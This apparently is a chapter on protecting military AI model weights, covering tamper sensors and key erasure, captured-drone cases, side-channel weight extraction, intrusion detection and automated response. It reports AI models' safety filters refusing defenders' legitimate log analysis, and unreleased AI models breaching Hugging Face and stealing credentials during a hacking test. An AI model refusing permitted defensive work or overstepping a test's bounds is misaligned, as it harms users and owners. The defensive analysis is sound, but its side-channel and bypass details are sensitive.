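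The module would make a model harder to change and maintain. To inspect the weights, try new software or replace a failed GPU, engineers would have to open the case or add functions to the interface, and each added function could give the weights another way to leak. Fine-tuning on new intelligence reports would have to happen inside the module or on another machine with equally strong protection. A model too large for one module would need encrypted links to others. *Model-Native Computing Architecture* describes a more rigid design that builds the weights permanently into the chip's transistors, so an armed force would need new chips for every new version of its model.

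Heat is another obstacle. In one of Asad and Grunseid's tests, a single B200 drew 728 watts, so eight could give off nearly six kilowatts. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) warns that an enclosure for AI chips must shed heat without weakening its security boundary, and that adapting existing enclosures may take substantial work.

For large models, the module is still a proposal, and Gekker and colleagues list it as something to design and build. They expect it will take at least five years to reach SL-5, the security level meant to withstand the most capable states. A drone detector looks like an easier place to start, because its whole model could fit in one chip's internal memory and running it would produce little heat.

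## Tamper detection and captured equipment

A device that an enemy may take to a laboratory needs physical protection, which comes in four kinds. Tamper evidence shows that someone has opened the device. Tamper resistance makes opening it slow and difficult. Tamper detection senses the attempt, and tamper response reacts to it, usually by erasing the device's keys.

Seals provide evidence of tampering. If the seal on a new server is broken, the staff at a base know not to install it, although a skilled person can sometimes lift a seal and replace it without leaving a mark. Seals are little help on a captured drone, which needs tamper resistance, detection and response. Resistance alone only delays the enemy. If hard resin around a circuit board delays them by two weeks, that may be long enough to protect tomorrow's radio codes but not a model that the whole fleet will use for another year.

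### From a cut wire to an erased key

The main sensor in many hardened devices is a conductive mesh, a flexible sheet printed with long, thin, winding wires. The maker wraps it around the circuit board and sets it in resin. A monitoring circuit runs a small current through the wires, and the current changes if a drill cuts one wire or presses two together. Other sensors detect attempts to bypass the mesh.

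| Sensor | Attack it should catch | Harmless event that can look the same |
|---|---|---|
| Conductive mesh | Drilling or cutting into the case | A crack from a hard landing |
| Light sensor | Opening the case | Sunlight through a split seam |
| Temperature sensor | Freezing the memory chips so that they keep their contents without power | A night on a winter airfield |
| Voltage sensor | Brief power disturbances meant to make the processor skip a check | A dip when the motors start |

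The key is in a small memory that forgets everything when it loses power, and a coin-sized battery keeps it alive while the drone is off. AMD builds a memory of this kind into its Zynq UltraScale+ chips. Suppose an enemy technician drills into a drone that has one:

1. The drill cuts a wire in the mesh and the current stops.
2. The monitoring circuit, which runs on the same battery as the key memory, raises an alarm within microseconds.
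3. The alarm goes straight to the key memory. It does not pass through the main processor, which may be off or under the technician's control.
4. A simple circuit overwrites the key with zeros.
5. If the drone is running, it also wipes the decrypted weights from its working memory.

This is zeroisation, erasing secrets so that nobody can recover them. The technician still has the storage chip, but it holds only encrypted weights.

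Erasing the weights themselves would take much longer than erasing the 32-byte key, which takes far less than a millisecond. At 100 megabytes a second, overwriting a drone's 10-megabyte detector takes a tenth of a second, and overwriting a 140-gigabyte language model takes 23 minutes. A coin battery also can't power a storage drive for long, and flash storage often writes new data to different cells, leaving the old copy in place.

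Erasing the key does not protect the model if another copy of the key exists, for example in a second drone that uses the same one. A key that stays in the same memory cells for years can also leave a faint trace that remains after erasure, so some chips regularly swap the stored ones and zeros. The key is also lost if the battery runs out. This keeps the key from an enemy, but a drone without its key cannot decrypt its own model, and a crew that takes one from storage may not discover this until the morning of an attack.

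### Keys from manufacturing variation

A physically unclonable function derives a key from the pattern a memory chip shows at power-up, so it needs no battery. Taghi Zadeh and Ahmadi cite tests in which most memory cells kept their preferred value over a wide range of temperatures, but a key with even one wrong bit is useless.

Designers therefore spread each bit of the key over several cells. Suppose the key bit is 1 and five cells start up as 10110 at the factory. The factory writes the key bit five times, 11111, and records where this differs from the pattern as 01001, which is called helper data. The helper data can be kept in ordinary storage because it doesn't reveal the key bit, as long as each cell is equally likely to favour 0 or 1. If one cell starts up differently in the field, the pattern might read 10010. Flipping the bits marked 1 in the helper data gives 11011, and the majority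 is still 1.

If each cell has a 5 per cent chance of flipping, a 256-bit key would come out wrong about one time in four with five cells per bit, and about once in 21,000 starts with 15. Using 15 cells per bit takes 3,840 cells, a very small piece of memory, and real products use more efficient codes.

If the owner encrypts each drone's weights with a key derived from a physically unclonable function in that drone's chip, the encrypted file is useless on another drone. But the key comes from a physical pattern in the silicon that a tamper alarm can't erase, so the drone has to destroy the helper data the chip uses to recreate the key. An attacker who copied the helper data before setting off the alarm can put it back. The chip also recreates the key for anyone who can start the drone normally. Battery-backed memory therefore seems better for a weapon that must erase its key on capture, while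 a physically unclonable function seems better for a sensor that must work after ten years on a shelf.

### False alarms

If an HSM in a data centre erases its master key by mistake, its officers can restore the key from a backup. If the same thing happens on a drone flying to a target, the drone cannot load its model the next time it needs to, and a vehicle crew may lose access to their model during combat.

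Suppose the tamper sensors raise a false alarm on one flight in 1,000. A force that flies 5,000 cheap drones a day would lose about five a day to false alarms, probably far fewer than it loses to jamming. The same rate would be hard to accept on a vehicle whose crew depend on the model to spot incoming missiles.

The designer could require two sensors to agree. If their errors are independent, false alarms fall to one flight in a million. But if each sensor catches 95 per cent of attacks, the pair catches only about 90 per cent. The errors are also unlikely to be independent in combat, since one nearby explosion can both crack the mesh and disturb the power supply.

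Rules for responding to tampering may work better if they change with the situation. Nobody can drill into a drone in flight, so it could record a mesh alarm and act only after landing. On the ground with its motors off, it could respond to any alarm at once. A timer could erase the key if the drone receives nothing from its owner for, say, six hours after landing, but a unit cut off by jamming would also lose its models.

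Sensitive tamper sensors can also make sabotage easier. Someone with a few minutes near a row of parked vehicles would not have time to steal a model, but might still be able to set off the tamper alarms and leave the vehicles without their models.

### The US anti-tamper programme

The US military calls this work anti-tamper. Its main public rule is the Department of Defense's *Anti-Tamper (AT)* (Directive 5200.47E, 2015, amended December 2020). The policy is to "deter, impede, detect, and respond to" the exploitation of critical program information, roughly the parts of a system that give US forces a technical advantage. The directive defines anti-tamper as engineering meant to "prevent or delay" exploitation, so the term includes protections that only slow an enemy down.

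An enemy that captures military equipment could develop countermeasures against it, copy the technology or alter the system. For a drone's AI model, the most urgent threat is probably countermeasures, such as camouflage tested on a stolen copy.

The Secretary of the Air Force runs the anti-tamper programme for the whole Department of Defense. The NSA recommends tools and confirms that a system's encryption is as strong as its anti-tamper protection requires. Each service must have its designs evaluated by people outside the programme that built them. The rules also cover exports, such as drones sold to allies, which an enemy can capture just as easily.

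Before a system is protected, managers have to identify its critical information under a companion instruction, the Department of Defense's *Critical Program Information (CPI) Identification and Protection* (2015). They then weigh the damage that losing this information would do and how exposed the system will be, and the protection must be cost-effective. The directive does not mention AI or model weights, so a programme manager has to decide whether a model counts as critical. A lightly modified public detector on a cheap drone might not qualify.

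Each programme's anti-tamper plan describes its protections, how to evaluate them and how to manage the keys. Outsiders can't see these plans, and even the blank template is on a site that requires a government access card, according to the Defense Acquisition University's *Critical Program Information Risk Assessment*. Some of this secrecy is justified, because an attacker who knew a sensor's threshold would know how carefully to drill to avoid triggering it. Because of the secrecy, most public evidence on how well equipment survives capture comes from actual captures.

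### The EP-3 in 2001

On April 1, 2001, a Chinese fighter collided with a US Navy EP-3 surveillance aircraft, which made an emergency landing on China's Hainan Island with 24 people on board. According to The Intercept's *Snowden Documents Reveal Scope of Secrets Exposed to China* (2017), Navy and NSA investigators thought the crew's time between the collision and the landing, about 40 minutes, was plenty to destroy or throw out everything sensitive.

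The crew still failed to destroy all the sensitive material. They spent roughly the first half of the time they had preparing to bail out or land in the sea. Only one of them had ever taken part in an in-flight destruction drill. They had no shredder, and the fire axe was blunt, so they tore paper by hand and bent laptops over a chair. They smashed the screens and controls of the signals equipment but left its most critical parts, the tuners and signal processors. China got all the data and software on the two most sensitive computers.

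The crew zeroed the memory of the aircraft's encryption devices. This was one of the few protective steps that worked, and it took no tools or strength.

They also had nearly a month's worth of future keys on board for no good reason. The military replaced that day's keys within 15 hours, but one key for authenticating GPS data had 250,000 users worldwide and took almost two weeks to replace. A drone fleet that shares a single model key would face the same delay after its first loss, which is a good reason to give every drone its own key.

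The investigators rated the intelligence losses medium to low but couldn't be certain, because nobody had kept a full inventory of the secret material on board. They recommended regular destruction drills, according to CBS News. A drone has no crew on board, so its designers have to decide before takeoff how it will destroy secret material.

### The RQ-170 in 2011

In December 2011 Iran captured an RQ-170, a stealthy American surveillance drone. According to the News Tribune, US officials said such drones had no self-destruct mechanism, while independent experts said heavy encryption would make it hard to get much intelligence from one.

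In April 2012, however, General Amir Ali Hajizadeh of Iran's Revolutionary Guard announced that his experts had recovered "part of the data that had been erased". The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Iran says it has taken data from U.S. drone* (2012) reports that his examples were the dates on which the drone had gone to California for technical work and then to Afghanistan, and a flight over Osama bin Laden's compound. But The Christian Science Monitor's *Iran's cyber prowess* quotes him telling state television on April 22 that "all of this has been decoded by us". That December he again announced that Iran had decoded all the data, according to the Associated Press (2012). Iranian television later showed video that it said came from the drone.

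None of this proves that Iran broke any encryption. Iran could have learned that stealth drones watched bin Laden's compound from American newspapers, which reported it in 2011. The maintenance dates are harder to guess but could have come from an unencrypted log. The video, if genuine, shows only that some recordings were readable. However, the American official who told reporters that the drone had malfunctioned and held little of value was anonymous and had an obvious interest in playing down the loss.

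The dispute is still unsettled. The owner of a captured drone should expect similar uncertainty, because it can't observe the enemy's examination and may never learn whether the drone erased its keys. The safe course is to treat everything the drone could still decrypt as compromised.

### Russian drones with Nvidia computers

Ukraine has been taking apart Russian weapons that contain Nvidia's Jetson modules since at least June 2025. Militarnyi's *NVIDIA Modules Used in Multiple Types of Russian AI-Powered Drones and Missiles* (2026) reports that Ukraine had found them in several types of drone and missile by November 2026. Some of these finds reveal much more about the AI than others.

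| Weapon | Hardware found | What Ukraine or outside analysts concluded about the AI |
|---|---|---|
| V2U drone | Jetson Orin in a Chinese minicomputer | It searches for and selects targets on its own |
| S-71M Monokhrom missile | Jetson Orin | It may use AI |
| Molniya drone | Jetson Orin with unencrypted storage | It navigates by stored terrain images and looks for listed types of object |

The V2U conclusion rests partly on the hardware. *Ukrainian intelligence reveals components of new Russian AI-powered drone* (Hubina, 2025) reports the first Ukrainian description of the drone's parts. *How Russia Is Building a Sovereign Drone Ecosystem for AI-Driven Autonomy* (Bondar, 2026) says that intercepted V2Us had no operator control equipment, had enough computing power for AI, and picked their own targets in combat. This is good evidence that a model was on board, but it doesn't show that anyone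 recovered one. The evidence for the missile is even weaker. *War&Sanctions* (Defence Intelligence of Ukraine, 2026) says only that the module "may indicate" the use of AI.

The Molniya drone that killed three people in Zaporizhzhia in July 2026 had an unencrypted module, so Ukrainian experts could view its terrain images and read code showing which objects it had been trained to attack, according to Meduza's *NYT* (2026). These reportedly included propane tanks. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia Jetson Orin-guided Russian AI drone killed three civilians in Ukraine* reports that modules from intact test drones were also unencrypted. The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone* (2026) notes that Nvidia confirmed the hardware from photographs. However, the account of what was stored on it comes only from the Ukrainian side.

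None of these reports says that Ukraine copied the weights and ran the model. It probably could have, since weights on an unencrypted drive can be copied like any other file. If it did, it would have good reason to keep that secret. The list of objects alone is useful, because a city that knows the drones look for propane tanks can cover or move them.

Russia could have prevented this fairly cheaply. In the study by Coston and colleagues, disk encryption was among the measures that kept the testers out of a Jetson. Russia may have omitted encryption because the Molniya, as Bondar describes, began as a volunteer project in garage workshops before the state paid to mass-produce it. A one-way attack drone could even load its model into working memory at launch and immediately erase the stored key. If the warhead then failed to explode, the decrypted weights would disappear soon after the drone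 lost power. However, a computer that restarted in mid-flight couldn't load its model again.

### Leaks that no sensor notices

A captor may not need to open the equipment to recover a model's weights. The side channels that can leak a key, such as a chip's power use and electromagnetic field, also vary slightly with the weights. Someone who records them while the model runs can test guesses about a weight against the recordings. This doesn't trigger the tamper sensors, because it breaks no wires and lets in no light.

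BarraCUDA, presented in 2025, recovered weights this way from an Nvidia Jetson Nano, an older relative of the module in the Russian drones. *Securing Deep Learning Hardware* (2026) reports that the attackers had physical possession of the device, knew the model's structure and could choose its inputs. They made about 15 million recordings over ten days with a probe close to the GPU. In 2024, TPUXtract, from North Carolina State University, had targeted Google's Edge TPU, a small AI chip. It recovered a model's structure, such as the type and size of each layer, with over 99 per cent accuracy, but not the weights.

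The two studies complement each other, but they used different chips, so neither demonstrates copying an unknown model from a captured drone. The conditions are still realistic for an enemy laboratory, which has the drone, can show its camera any picture, and can buy identical modules to practise on for a few hundred dollars each. Many detectors also have a published structure.

Such practice helps with profiled attacks, in which the attacker first learns how a chip leaks by measuring one they control. *Guess My Weight* (2026) used this approach to recover one single-precision (32-bit) weight from power measurements, far short of the 10 million weights in a drone detector. However, *Kraken* (2026) points out that an attacker often doesn't need every weight. If a drone maker took a public model and retrained only the last layers, only those layers are secret.

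*Kraken* also made close-range attacks on GPUs more efficient, partly by modelling how a GPU uses energy when it handles a group of calculations together. The researchers also detected leakage from a language model on an RTX 4090, a powerful desktop graphics card, in the far field, meaning without a probe right beside the chip. This second result could matter more in the long run. A sealed case with a mesh stops a close probe, because the attacker has to cut through the mesh to place it, but it would not necessarily stop a measurement from outside the case. So far the far-field result is a proof of concept, and nobody has used it to copy a large model.

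An enemy may value conversations with a language model on a field computer more than the model's weights. *Physical Side-Channel Attacks on Edge LLMs* (2026) describes extracting both a model's output and its users' prompts. An enemy who did this near a command post would learn what the staff were asking about that day.

Hardware that does many calculations at once is harder to attack because the signals from those calculations overlap. *Influence of Parallelism in Vector-Multiplication Units on Correlation Power Analysis* (2026) cites one attack that became more complicated when part of the model handled two channels of data instead of one. But it also cites an attack that separated weights processed in parallel, so overlap alone is a weak defence. Shuffling the order of calculations is a stronger defence, as is masking, which splits each number into random pieces that the chip processes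 separately. Masking at least doubles the work, which is difficult for a small drone computer that has to keep up with live video.

Limiting how often the model runs is a cheaper defence. A model that processes 30 frames a second runs 54,000 times in a half-hour flight. If each of BarraCUDA's recordings took one run, the attack needed about 15 million runs, as many as 278 such flights. Requiring fresh authorisation after every 200,000 runs would hardly inconvenience the drone's owner. The limit would have to come down as attacks improve, and the counter must be stored where the captor cannot reset it.

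The crew could also load a new key before each flight and store it only in memory that loses its contents without power. A captor who recovers the drone after its battery has died then can't run the model or take measurements while it runs. The device that holds the crew's keys would still need its own mesh, sensors and battery, but a unit has far fewer of these devices than drones.

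## Intrusion detection

Every protection described so far can fail without anyone noticing. At Cloud One, staff reportedly spotted the hackers only because they happened to be doing an upgrade. An intrusion detection system (IDS) is meant to reveal attacks sooner. It monitors network traffic or individual machines and raises an alarm at signs of an attack, much as tamper sensors do for captured equipment. A person or another program still has to act on the alarm.

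### What sensors record around a model server

A network sensor gets a copy of the traffic passing one point, usually from the switch that connects the machines. It records which machines communicate, when, and how much data they exchange. A host sensor is a program on a single machine that records which programs start, which files they open and who logs in. The two would record quite different activity around the targeting model from earlier sections.

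| Event | Network sensor | Host sensor |
|---|---|---|
| The dashboard asks the storage server for the weights | A connection between zones that never normally communicate | A refused request in the storage server's log |
| An unknown program starts on the model server | Nothing until it contacts another machine | The program's name, hash and account |
| The weights leave over an encrypted connection | The amount of data, the destination and the time | Which program read the file and opened the connection |
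| A Rowhammer attack flips bits in GPU memory | Nothing | An unusual number of memory errors |
| A painted truck fools the model | Nothing | Nothing |

Zero trust makes network monitoring harder because it encrypts the traffic between programs. A network sensor can record that the model server sent 140 gigabytes to an unfamiliar address, but not that the data was a set of weights. The size of that transfer alone should be enough to raise an alarm.

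The host sensor observes the machine's activity more closely, but an intruder who takes over the machine can switch the sensor off or feed it false records. The sensor should therefore send each record immediately to a separate machine, ideally through a data diode so that the intruder can't get into that machine as well. A sensor that suddenly stops reporting should also set off an alarm.

Confidential computing hides a virtual machine's memory from any sensor in the hypervisor, so the owner has to put a sensor inside the protected virtual machine. This sensor is one more program that could contain a flaw.

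### Signatures and anomalies

An IDS can look for known attacks or for unusual behaviour. An attack signature (unrelated to a digital signature) is a pattern that a known attack leaves behind, such as the hash of a malicious file or a telltale sequence of commands. Signature detection raises few false alarms, and a match shows the analyst what has happened. It misses attacks that nobody has described yet, and attackers can often change a tool to avoid the pattern.

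Anomaly detection instead models normal activity and flags departures from it. It may catch new attacks, but it can also flag legitimate users who do something unusual. A model server is one of the easier machines to monitor this way because it does so little. It loads its weights once a night, takes questions from one program and sends back short answers, so a second read of the weights at noon would stand out.

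A thief who copies data slowly is harder to catch. Suppose the server sends out an average of 2 gigabytes a day, with a standard deviation (a measure of the usual variation) of 0.3 gigabytes, and the alarm goes off at 3.2 gigabytes, four standard deviations above the average. A thief who copies an extra 0.5 gigabytes a day would set it off only about one day in a hundred and would have all 140 gigabytes in 40 weeks.

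Averaging traffic over a longer period would catch this thief. If traffic varies independently from day to day, the 30-day average has a standard deviation of 0.3/√30, or about 0.055 gigabytes, so an extra half a gigabyte a day is about nine standard deviations above normal. Averaging would not reveal the theft of a drone's 10-megabyte detector, because the file is only one-thirtieth the size of the standard deviation in a single day's traffic.

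### Ten real alarms among ten thousand

The rarity of hostile events limits an intrusion detection system (IDS) more than any weakness in its sensors does. On a network with 10 million events a day, 10 of them hostile, an IDS that catches 99 per cent of hostile events and wrongly flags 0.1 per cent of harmless ones produces about 10 true alarms and 10,000 false ones. If an analyst needs five minutes to check each alarm, checking a day's alarms takes about 830 hours, which is a full eight-hour shift for over 100 people.

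With *n* events, *h* of them hostile, a detection rate *d* and a false positive rate *f*, the share of alarms that are real is:

*real share = hd / (hd + (n − h)f)*

For at least half the alarms to be real, false alarms must not outnumber true ones, so *f* can be at most *hd/(n − h)*. Here that is 9.9 divided by 9,999,990, or about one in a million.

| False positive rate | False alarms a day | Share of alarms that are real |
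|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 10,000 | 0.1% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1,000 | 1% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 100 | 9% |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 10 | 50% |

Hostile activity is so rare that even a low false positive rate can make a large share of an intrusion detector's alarms false. Stefan Axelsson, a Swedish computer scientist, described this problem in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (2000). His example had a million records a day, 20 of them hostile. Even with perfect detection, a false positive rate of one in 100,000 made a third of the alarms false. Improving the detection rate hardly helps, because going from 99 to 100 per cent would add only one true alarm every five days.

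Alahmadi, Axon and Martinovic surveyed 20 security staff and interviewed 21 analysts for *99% False Positives* (2022). The analysts attributed many useless alarms to legitimate activity that the tool had described correctly. For example, an administrator who copies a large model to a backup server looks very much like someone stealing it.

One way to reduce false alarms is to monitor fewer events. If only three programs a day have a reason to open the weights file, a sensor on that file with a false positive rate of 0.1 per cent would raise about one false alarm a year. The owner can also plant a decoy, such as a fake weights file with a tempting name. Nobody has a legitimate reason to open it, so almost every alarm is worth investigating.

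Another way to reduce false alarms is to require two sensors to agree, but as with tamper sensors, their mistakes are often not independent. For example, an administrator's backup can cause both an unusual file read and an unusual burst of traffic, which would set off both sensors.

### Slowing a thief down

An alarm can't stop the theft of a model's weights if nobody reads it until the transfer has finished. A file of *S* bytes takes *8S/r* seconds to transfer at *r* bits per second, because each byte has eight bits. The owner can lengthen this time by limiting *r*.

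| Model | Size | At 1 gigabit a second | At 10 megabits a second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language model with 500 billion weights | 1 terabyte | 2.2 hours | 9.3 days |
| The targeting model | 140 gigabytes | 19 minutes | 31 hours |
| A fairly large drone model | 50 megabytes | 0.4 seconds | 40 seconds |

Limiting the server's connection to 10 megabits a second increases the time needed to steal the largest model from an evening to more than a week, which gives a security team a fair chance of noticing. The limit does almost nothing to protect the 50-megabyte drone model. Stealing that model would take 9.3 days only if the owner cut the connection to 500 bits a second, or about 60 characters a second, and the server could then do hardly anything else.

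The limit must also allow legitimate traffic. If 10,000 people used a chat assistant at once and each received 50 tokens a second at four bytes a token, the answers alone would need 16 megabits a second. GenAI.mil could probably operate under a limit of about that size if it served only text. A system that sends out drone video would need a higher limit, so its owner would do better to put the model and the video on separate machines with separate limits.

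The theft could take less than 9.3 days, because a thief who controls the server can compress the weights before sending them. Storing each weight in four bits instead of 16, for instance, would cut the time to 2.3 days, though the copy would work slightly less well. The limit must also apply to the total traffic leaving the zone, since a thief with ten routes out could otherwise send data ten times as fast. It does not stop someone from carrying a drive out of the building.

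At least one leading developer uses such limits. When Anthropic tightened its security in May 2025, it announced "preliminary egress bandwidth controls" on the systems that hold its weights, and explained that the size of the weights gives the defender an advantage. RAND's playbook recommends physically limiting the bandwidth between networks that hold weights and the outside world. NIST's SP 800-53, the catalogue of controls that US agencies use, is vaguer. It suggests comparing outgoing traffic with the expected volume but sets no maximum rate.

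### The data bus inside an aircraft

Much of the traffic worth monitoring on a weapon stays inside the vehicle. Many military aircraft and some ground vehicles connect their navigation, radios and weapons through MIL-STD-1553, a data bus (a cable that several devices share) from the 1970s. One device, the bus controller, requests data from up to 31 others or sends them commands, and they reply. The designers wanted the bus to keep working when parts fail, but they included no way to verify who sent a message. A malicious device can therefore impersonate another. If a vehicle's AI computer sends target positions over the bus, a malicious device could send different ones in its place.

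The bus is easier to monitor than an office network because its traffic follows a schedule. The navigation unit may send position data 50 times a second in the same format, so a message that is early, late or out of order looks suspicious.

*AnoMili* (Levy, Maman and colleagues, 2022) tests a four-part intrusion detection system for the 1553 data bus. The first part detects any new device on the cable, even one that only listens. The second recognises each legitimate device by its electrical fingerprint, to notice when one imitates another. The third checks whether each message makes sense in its context, and the fourth explains the alarm to a person. The team attacked two test benches built from real 1553 hardware. The parts that detect or prevent attacks each caught more than 99.45 per cent of them, with few false alarms, and the context check made no mistakes on a set of recordings from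 earlier research.

Those results are good, but the base rate problem applies here too. A busy 1553 bus might carry 1,000 messages a second. A false positive rate of 0.1 per cent would give the pilot one false alarm a second, and even one in a million would give about seven on a two-hour flight. The results also come from laboratory benches. Electrical fingerprints can shift with heat and age, so one recorded in a hangar may not match at altitude.

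A two-seat aircraft on a combat mission has nobody free to investigate alarms. The safest arrangement is probably a sensor that can listen to the bus but not transmit on it, with specialists reading its records after landing. This arrangement can find a rogue device planted during maintenance, but too late to protect the flight on which the device first acts. A sensor that blocks suspicious messages could act in time, but it might also block a real command to the flight controls.

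None of this helps if a genuine device sends the false message. If someone tampers with the weights in the AI computer, its target positions still arrive on schedule, in the right format and with the right electrical fingerprint.

### High scores in the laboratory

Machine-learning detectors regularly score above 99 per cent in published tests. *Machine Learning in Network Intrusion Detection* (2024), by Cantone, Marrocco and Bria, shows why buyers should be wary of such scores. The team trained four kinds of classifier on recordings of normal and hostile traffic from four datasets. A classifier's results were nearly perfect on traffic from the dataset it was trained on, but mostly no better than chance on another dataset, even though the attacks were of similar types. The classifiers had apparently learned the peculiarities of one network instead of what an attack looks like.

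Test design also inflates scores. In *Dos and Don'ts of Machine Learning in Computer Security* (2022), Arp, Quiring and colleagues reviewed 30 papers from leading security conferences and found at least three serious pitfalls in each. A common pitfall is ignoring the base rate, for example by testing on data where much of the traffic is hostile. If half of 1,000 test events were hostile, the IDS described above would raise about 495 true alarms and an average of 0.5 false alarms.

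Neither work tested detectors on a live military network, and there is little public evidence of how they perform on one. They may well perform worse there than on an office network. Maven's users doubled between January and September 2026, so a detector that learned normal traffic in January would have flagged much of September's traffic as abnormal. The first day of a war would change traffic even more. A sensible buyer would run a detector on its own network for a few months, have a red team attack at unannounced times, and compare the total number of alarms with the number of actual attacks.

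### An AI intruder at Hugging Face

In July 2026 a machine-learning detector caught a serious intrusion by an automated attacker at Hugging Face, which runs the main website for sharing AI models and datasets. According to the company's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), a malicious dataset exploited two weaknesses in the software that processes uploads and ran code on one of its machines. The attacker took credentials from there and moved into several internal clusters over a weekend.

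Criminals had already used AI to write code and phishing emails, but Axios' *Hugging Face says AI agent behind internal breach* (2026) notes that an autonomous agent system carried out the whole attack on Hugging Face. Hugging Face's *Anatomy of a frontier-lab agent intrusion* (2026) counts 17,613 actions between July 9 and July 13, an average of about 150 an hour, with a spike on the third day, a Saturday.

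Hugging Face, which uses a language model to sort its security records, detected the attack from several weak signals together rather than a single alarm. The company then had AI agents read the full log. In hours instead of days, the agents reconstructed the timeline, listed the stolen credentials and separated real damage from decoy activity.

The number of actions may have helped the defenders. If an intruder took 3,500 actions a day on the imaginary network with 10 million events, the same IDS would raise almost 3,500 true alarms alongside the 10,000 false ones, so about one in four alarms would be real instead of one in a thousand. Defenders would lose that advantage against an AI intruder that limited itself to ten actions a day, which would be as hard to find as a careful human.

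Hugging Face has since changed its alerting so that a serious signal reaches a responder within minutes on any day of the week, which suggests that the alert for this attack had waited over the weekend. When its staff first sent the attack logs to leading commercial models for analysis, the models' safety filters blocked the requests because they could not tell a defender from an attacker. The staff instead ran GLM-5.2, a Chinese model whose weights anyone can download, on their own machines. The Pentagon could hardly use a Chinese model, so it would need an approved model ready on each classified network, tested on real attack logs before an emergency.

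On July 21 OpenAI announced that its own unreleased models had attacked Hugging Face during a test of their hacking ability, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Models Breach Hugging Face During Cyber Evaluation* (2026). OpenAI had been slower than Hugging Face to notice. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) records that OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on July 16 to ask whether the attack had affected OpenAI. OpenAI found signs of a break-in on its own systems on July 19. It realised that the two were the same incident only the next day, when it asked Hugging Face to cancel some stolen credentials.

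So an organisation that tests capable models needs to watch what leaves its network as closely as what comes in. Faster information sharing would have helped too, and the experts Gekker and colleagues consulted ranked it second in importance among their priorities for AI security.

Stanton, DISA's director, called the incident "eye-opening" but told Harper that the Pentagon doesn't need separate defences against commercial models that go astray, because "it doesn't matter if it was intentional or not".

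An intruder's intent surely doesn't matter for keeping it out. A gateway blocks a forbidden request whatever the reason behind it, and a sensor on the weights file works the same way. Intent matters more after the alarm has gone off. An accidental attack may end with a phone call to the company that owns the model, while a hostile state will keep trying. A government that mistakes an accident for a state attack might retaliate against a country that had nothing to do with it.

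### ARTEX and the spy agencies

ARTEX is a Chinese-made, open-source program that uses a language model to carry out a chain of hacking steps. In November 2026 it became the suspected tool in a breach of American spy agencies. The Straits Times' *US spy agencies suffer breach of some unclassified information* (2026) reported that the CIA and at least two other agencies had recently discovered the breach. The breach affected a system for analysing open sources such as news and commercial satellite images. Officials said it exposed no classified material.

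The evidence for ARTEX's role is still thin. ThreatRoundup's *Hackers Hit the CIA’s Unclassified Open-Source Intel System* (2026) noted that neither the CIA nor the Office of the Director of National Intelligence had confirmed it, and that nobody had published how the intruders got in or what traces they left. Constantin's *China-linked hackers used Artex to breach CIA and FBI systems* (2026) reported that by December 6 officials were linking the tool and hackers tied to China to breaches at the CIA and the FBI.

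If the reports are right, the agencies may have had some warning. Bureau of AI's *ARTEX AI hacking framework reportedly used in breach of CIA and ODNI* (2026) notes that the FBI issued an alert about criminal use of ARTEX 11 days before the news broke, though the break-in may have come before the alert.

Everyone who uses ARTEX unchanged is likely to leave similar traces, which defenders can look for. ThreatRoundup mentions a free set of detection rules based on the tool's behaviour. But anyone can edit an open-source program, and a language model can reach the same goal with different commands each time. Rules that look for a behaviour, such as one account trying to access hundreds of systems in a minute, should therefore last longer than rules that look for an exact command, which will soon be outdated.

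### Should the response be automatic?

A thief with a gigabit connection needs 19 minutes to copy the targeting model. If an analyst takes five minutes to open the alarm and 15 to understand it, the thief already has the model. This is the main argument for letting software respond by itself, and the argument gets stronger as attackers automate. Stanton wants the Pentagon to automate configuration changes and to defend its networks "agentically", with its own AI agents. *Decades of delayed maintenance has left Pentagon networks in ‘potential peril’* (2026) quotes him calling the ways an enemy could use such agents "mind-boggling in terms of the complexity".

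*US cyber leaders look to AI to augment network activities* (Demarest, 2023) reports that Lieutenant General Maria Barrett, then head of Army Cyber Command, was comfortable with automating network operations and compared it to using an autopilot. If planes can fly and land that way, she said, it is "not scary to run a network in an automated way". Automating a network is harder, though, because engineers understand an aircraft's behaviour in more detail than a network's, and attackers study networks for weaknesses.

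Stanton also gives the best argument against automation. He asked his audience to imagine automating a single configuration change on their own networks and to consider its "second- and third-order effects". Disconnecting a suspicious server might also cut off a database that an artillery unit depends on, and nobody may know about that link until it breaks. Neglected networks have more of these unknown dependencies, and the Pentagon has delayed maintenance on its networks for decades. Resnick warned that a defender who disconnects the wrong machine on a weapon achieves what the attacker wanted.

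The choice doesn't have to be the same for every action. Let *p* be the chance that an alarm is real, *b* the harm that a quick response prevents and *c* the harm it does if the alarm is false. Acting at once is worthwhile on average when *pb > (1 − p)c*, or:

*p > c / (b + c)*

The next table sets *b*, the value of saving the targeting model, at 1,000 and uses rough guesses for *c*. The last column gives the false positive rate at which the earlier IDS would roughly reach the required *p*.

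| Automatic action | *c* | Required *p* | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow outgoing traffic to 10 megabits a second | 1 | 0.1% | 1 in 1,000 |
| End one user's session | 10 | 1% | 1 in 10,000 |
| Disconnect the model server during a battle | 100 | 9% | 1 in 100,000 |

Slowing the server's traffic is the obvious response to an alert. It stretches a 19-minute transfer to 31 hours, a person can undo it in seconds, and the analysts' short answers still get through. If the server slows down 10,000 times a day, a permanent limit would work about as well. Disconnecting the server requires either a detector a hundred times more precise or a person who checks the alert first.

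An enemy who knows which events trigger an automatic response can cause them on purpose. If five failed logins lock an account, an intruder who can't steal a general's password can still lock the general out on the morning of an attack. Automatic responses therefore need limits. For example, software might be allowed to disconnect one of four model servers on its own but need a person's approval to disconnect another.

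A command could test this at low risk by letting the software recommend actions for a few months without carrying them out. Its staff would then compare the recommendations with what they did themselves, and hand over to the software only the actions it rarely got wrong. The comparison would be more useful if it included a few nights and weekends, when the analysts are slowest.

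## Hostile inputs and AI agents with valid credentials

An intrusion detection system may have nothing to flag when an attack comes through an AI system's normal inputs. A drone has to process whatever its camera captures, and a chat assistant has to read the documents its users give it. An enemy who controls some of that material can mislead the model without stealing a password or changing a file. With a simple assistant, the result is a wrong answer. An AI agent can do more harm because it acts on what it reads, using the permissions of the person it works for.

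### Altered objects

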